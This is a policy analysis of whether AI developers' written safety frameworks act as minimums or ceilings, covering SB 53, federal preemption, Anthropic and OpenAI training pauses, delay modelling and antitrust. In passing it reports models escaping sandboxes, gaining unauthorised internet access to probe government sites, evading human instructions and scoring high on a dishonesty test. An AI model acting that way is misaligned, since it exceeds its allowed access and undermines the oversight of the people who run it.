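SB 53's reporting rules are poorly suited to this kind of incident. Most of its categories of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A cyberattack that hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers might therefore not have to report an incident that serves as an early warning.

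OpenAI's compliance framework may matter more. Two months before the attack, OpenAI wrote in it that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in a closed environment with limited outside connections. A court could compare this statement with what happened, which would be hard to do with a promise of "appropriate" security. But OpenAI could reply that restricting connections by default does not guarantee that no model will escape. If the statement hurts OpenAI in court, other companies may leave such details out of their frameworks.

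### Whether federal law would turn the minimum into a maximum

Federal law can override SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump signed the *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state laws. The order did not itself cancel SB 53. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

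The effect of an override depends on what replaces the state laws:

- If Congress puts nothing in their place, safety frameworks become voluntary again in the United States, and the legal minimum disappears.
- If it copies SB 53 and forbids states to ask for more, California's minimum becomes the most that any state can require, and Illinois loses its audits.
- If it copies SB 53 but lets states add to it, the whole country gets a minimum that can still rise.
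- If it sets a stricter national standard, the minimum rises at once, but later increases depend on Congress.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework based on what the states already agree on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes the plan as writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, which could preserve the audits. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that the three states were moving towards "a common baseline". In Lyon and Maxwell's model, companies do just enough to head off a stricter law. A company that expects stricter state laws has a similar reason to support a moderate national one.

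*The Frontier Act*, a U.S. House bill, would go further than SB 53 by having licensed outside bodies assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. A company could then fail the assessment because its promises were too weak, so it could no longer safely avoid liability by making them vaguer.

The three state laws are the closest thing to a ratchet in American AI policy. New York set a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California, and Illinois then added audits. Legislatures, not developers, raised these minimums, in less than a year. A federal law that barred states from adding requirements would end this process. Developers could still do more than the law required, but they would have less reason to prepare for a stricter rule from the next state.

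## Whether developers do more than their written minimum

If a written minimum has become a ceiling, we would expect developers to do what their frameworks require and no more. Since mid-2025, several companies have delayed models or added safeguards at some disadvantage to themselves. These actions count against the ceiling hypothesis only if they went beyond what the company's own policy required at the time.

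### Anthropic's safeguards and delays

Anthropic did not go beyond its written minimum when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because its policy required them for any model it couldn't show to be well short of the threshold.

Anthropic went beyond its policy when it held back its Mythos models in 2026. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company first had models of this class in February. Until June it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. None of the capability thresholds in version 3.0 of the policy concerned cyberattacks, so they can't have required the delay. Amodei said that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

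Amodei gave this account in October, in a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. The list also included biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He was answering Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised the company's response to a backlash over its leaked AI safety bill. Amodei therefore had a reason to pick the most flattering examples, but the Mythos dates are specific enough for others to challenge.

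On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced three more measures:

- It delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

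Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to safety work. Amodei said no incident prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January.

Anthropic's written policy did not require these steps. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still listed July's version 3.4 as current. The company is therefore doing more than its written minimum, which it has not raised. Amodei writes that he hopes to formalise the steps over time, but until he does, Anthropic can drop any of them without revising its policy.

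Outsiders would need Anthropic's training schedule to know how much the delay sets it back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

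Investors did not seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, particularly eleven days after a company lists, so this is weak evidence that restraint does little financial harm. It is still some evidence against the view that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

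Anthropic was also under pressure. The same article describes growing calls for a slowdown after AI models appeared to evade human instructions. Weeks before the announcement, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

In a smaller case, Anthropic's roadmap set a non-binding goal of matching its bug bounty programme at finding weaknesses. The company had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic assessed its own work, but the result fits Karnofsky's argument that ambitious, achievable goals produce more effort than rules do.

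### Pauses at OpenAI and a filter at Moonshot

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its own models had caused trouble. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, and it slowed work on the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the evidence about Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face as reasons for tightening its safeguards.

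OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, and the company didn't confirm that Astra had reached it until 1 September. So OpenAI acted a few weeks before the rule clearly applied, which is somewhat more than the minimum. But a company that expects to cross a threshold has good reason to prepare.

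OpenAI was under strong outside pressure. California had opened its investigation that month, and TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* reported that Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the field would need shared standards but that his company "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

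OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models by 24 October, after a security overhaul, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

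It is hard to say whether this episode counts as doing more than the written minimum. OpenAI gave up weeks of training on its best models, but because its controls had failed. Four months earlier, OpenAI had written in its framework under California law that models run with restricted outside connections by default. Both pauses were short, so they don't refute Karnofsky's doubt that a frontier company would pause for long on its own.

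The Chinese developer Moonshot also gave up some capability for safety, though it is not among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

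Filtering the data makes particular sense for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can undo refusal training but can't as easily restore knowledge the model never learned. The new model is less dangerous than it would have been without the filter, but it is still far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model, which scored only 33%.

### Releases that fell short

A developer can test less thoroughly without breaking any rule. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months previously. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Its framework set no minimum testing time, so one measure of effort fell without any change to the written minimum.

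Other cases involve a specific promise. The TechCrunch articles *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* and *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* cover two safety reports that were late or missing in spring 2025. The table lists both cases with the three disputes that the Midas Project raised.

| Release | Promise | What happened | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
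| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Report publicly on significant new models | Google published the first report about three weeks after release | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Report publicly on significant new models | OpenAI released it without a safety report | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's coding model, August 2025 | Keep dishonesty below 50% on one test | The model scored 71.9% | The limit did not cover coding models |
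| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Guard against deception and sabotage at the High cyber threshold | OpenAI released it without those safeguards, according to the Midas Project | The rule covered only models that can also work alone for long periods |
| Google's updated Deep Think, February 2026 | Run new evaluations after a material increase in performance | Google did not at first point to any new evaluations | Earlier evaluations applied; later, that it had run more |

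In four of the five cases, the developer said its promise did not cover the model. Some of these replies may be right, since GPT-4.1 was arguably a modest update. A late report is also much less serious than a missing safeguard. But a developer that decides which models its rules cover can lower its effective minimum one release at a time, without making the revisions that Zhu counted.

### What outsiders get to see

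A tally of these episodes would be weak evidence of how developers usually behave, because companies announce their restraint, often in an essay by the chief executive, while their lapses come out through leaks, lawsuits or a watchdog that reads the documents closely. Suppose developers exceed their minimum in ten decisions and fall short in ten others. If they announce nine of the decisions that exceeded it and outsiders discover two of those that fell short, the public record will show nine good decisions and two bad ones.

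The public evidence can also make developers look less careful than they are. They may keep good security work secret, and journalists have more reason to write about a skipped test than a routine one. But a company can correct that impression by publishing what it did, whereas outsiders usually can't find a lapse that nobody discloses.

Evaluators working inside the companies would reduce the problem. In September 2026 Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Its written policy required outside review only in narrow circumstances, so this too went beyond the minimum. METR based its finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress on internal data and staff interviews, which were not available to readers of the company's public documents.

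But Anthropic invited METR in, and companies with more to hide are less likely to do so. Amodei now wants a law requiring every frontier developer to give evaluators roughly the access that employees have.

### How far one developer's delay moves the frontier

Even when a developer makes sacrifices to slow down, dangerous capabilities may arrive only slightly later. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled Anthropic's November measures in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). It estimated that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

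The estimate is so low because Anthropic has delayed a training run while its research continues. Its researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models and use what they learn when the run starts. If the next model would make research 5% faster, for example, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two days.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to every new model. If each model doubled the speed of research, each wait would put the company about seven days behind, or 28 days after four models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table compares its results with Lifland's medians.

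| Wait before using each new model for research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

(Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei has proposed as a legal requirement.)

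All these estimates come from one model, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They also assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic has so far adopted the wait only as an experiment.

Competition further reduces the effect of a delay. Suppose the leading developer would reach a dangerous capability on day 300 and its closest rival on day 320. If the leader waits 42 days, the capability still arrives on day 320, so the world gains 20 days. If both developers would reach it on the same day, the world would gain nothing. Something similar happened with Mythos. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the staged release gave defenders a head start of only some months.

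These estimates measure only time, but Anthropic delayed its training run mainly to improve the security and alignment of one model. Six weeks might be enough to make that model's weights much harder to steal, even if other developers reach the same capabilities on schedule. The ceiling hypothesis is also about effort, and moving 100 engineers to safety work is an effort whether or not frontier development slows.

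Lifland supports the measures but thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China. Amodei is more hopeful about action within the United States. Neither expects one company's restraint to be enough.

### Slowing down together under antitrust law

Developers could gain more time by slowing down together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay a model on its own, but if several companies agree on a delay, their customers can argue that they have acted like a cartel cutting production to keep prices up.

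On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show more than similar statements, since courts don't usually infer an agreement just because competitors behave alike. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about safety talks with competitors.

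Good intentions are not a reliable defence. An engineers' society had banned its members from competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down the ban and held that the society could not defend it by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed on a slower pace might have to make much the same argument.

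Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Regulators could issue guidance on which forms of cooperation the government considers acceptable. Sharing test methods or incident reports is much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. But guidance doesn't bind courts or stop private lawsuits like the September case, which private customers brought.

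An antitrust exemption would give companies more protection, but it could also help them agree to do less. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers with a broad exemption could similarly agree to treat a modest minimum safety standard as the maximum. A narrower exemption could cover only agreements that add safeguards and leave each company free to exceed them.

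There are two other ways to bring about the delay without an agreement between companies. Each developer can respond independently to what it sees its rivals do, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, but this works poorly when developers can't see each other's internal AI models. The government can also require the delay by law. Companies are generally free to lobby together for such a law, and it would bind every developer, including those that care least about safety.
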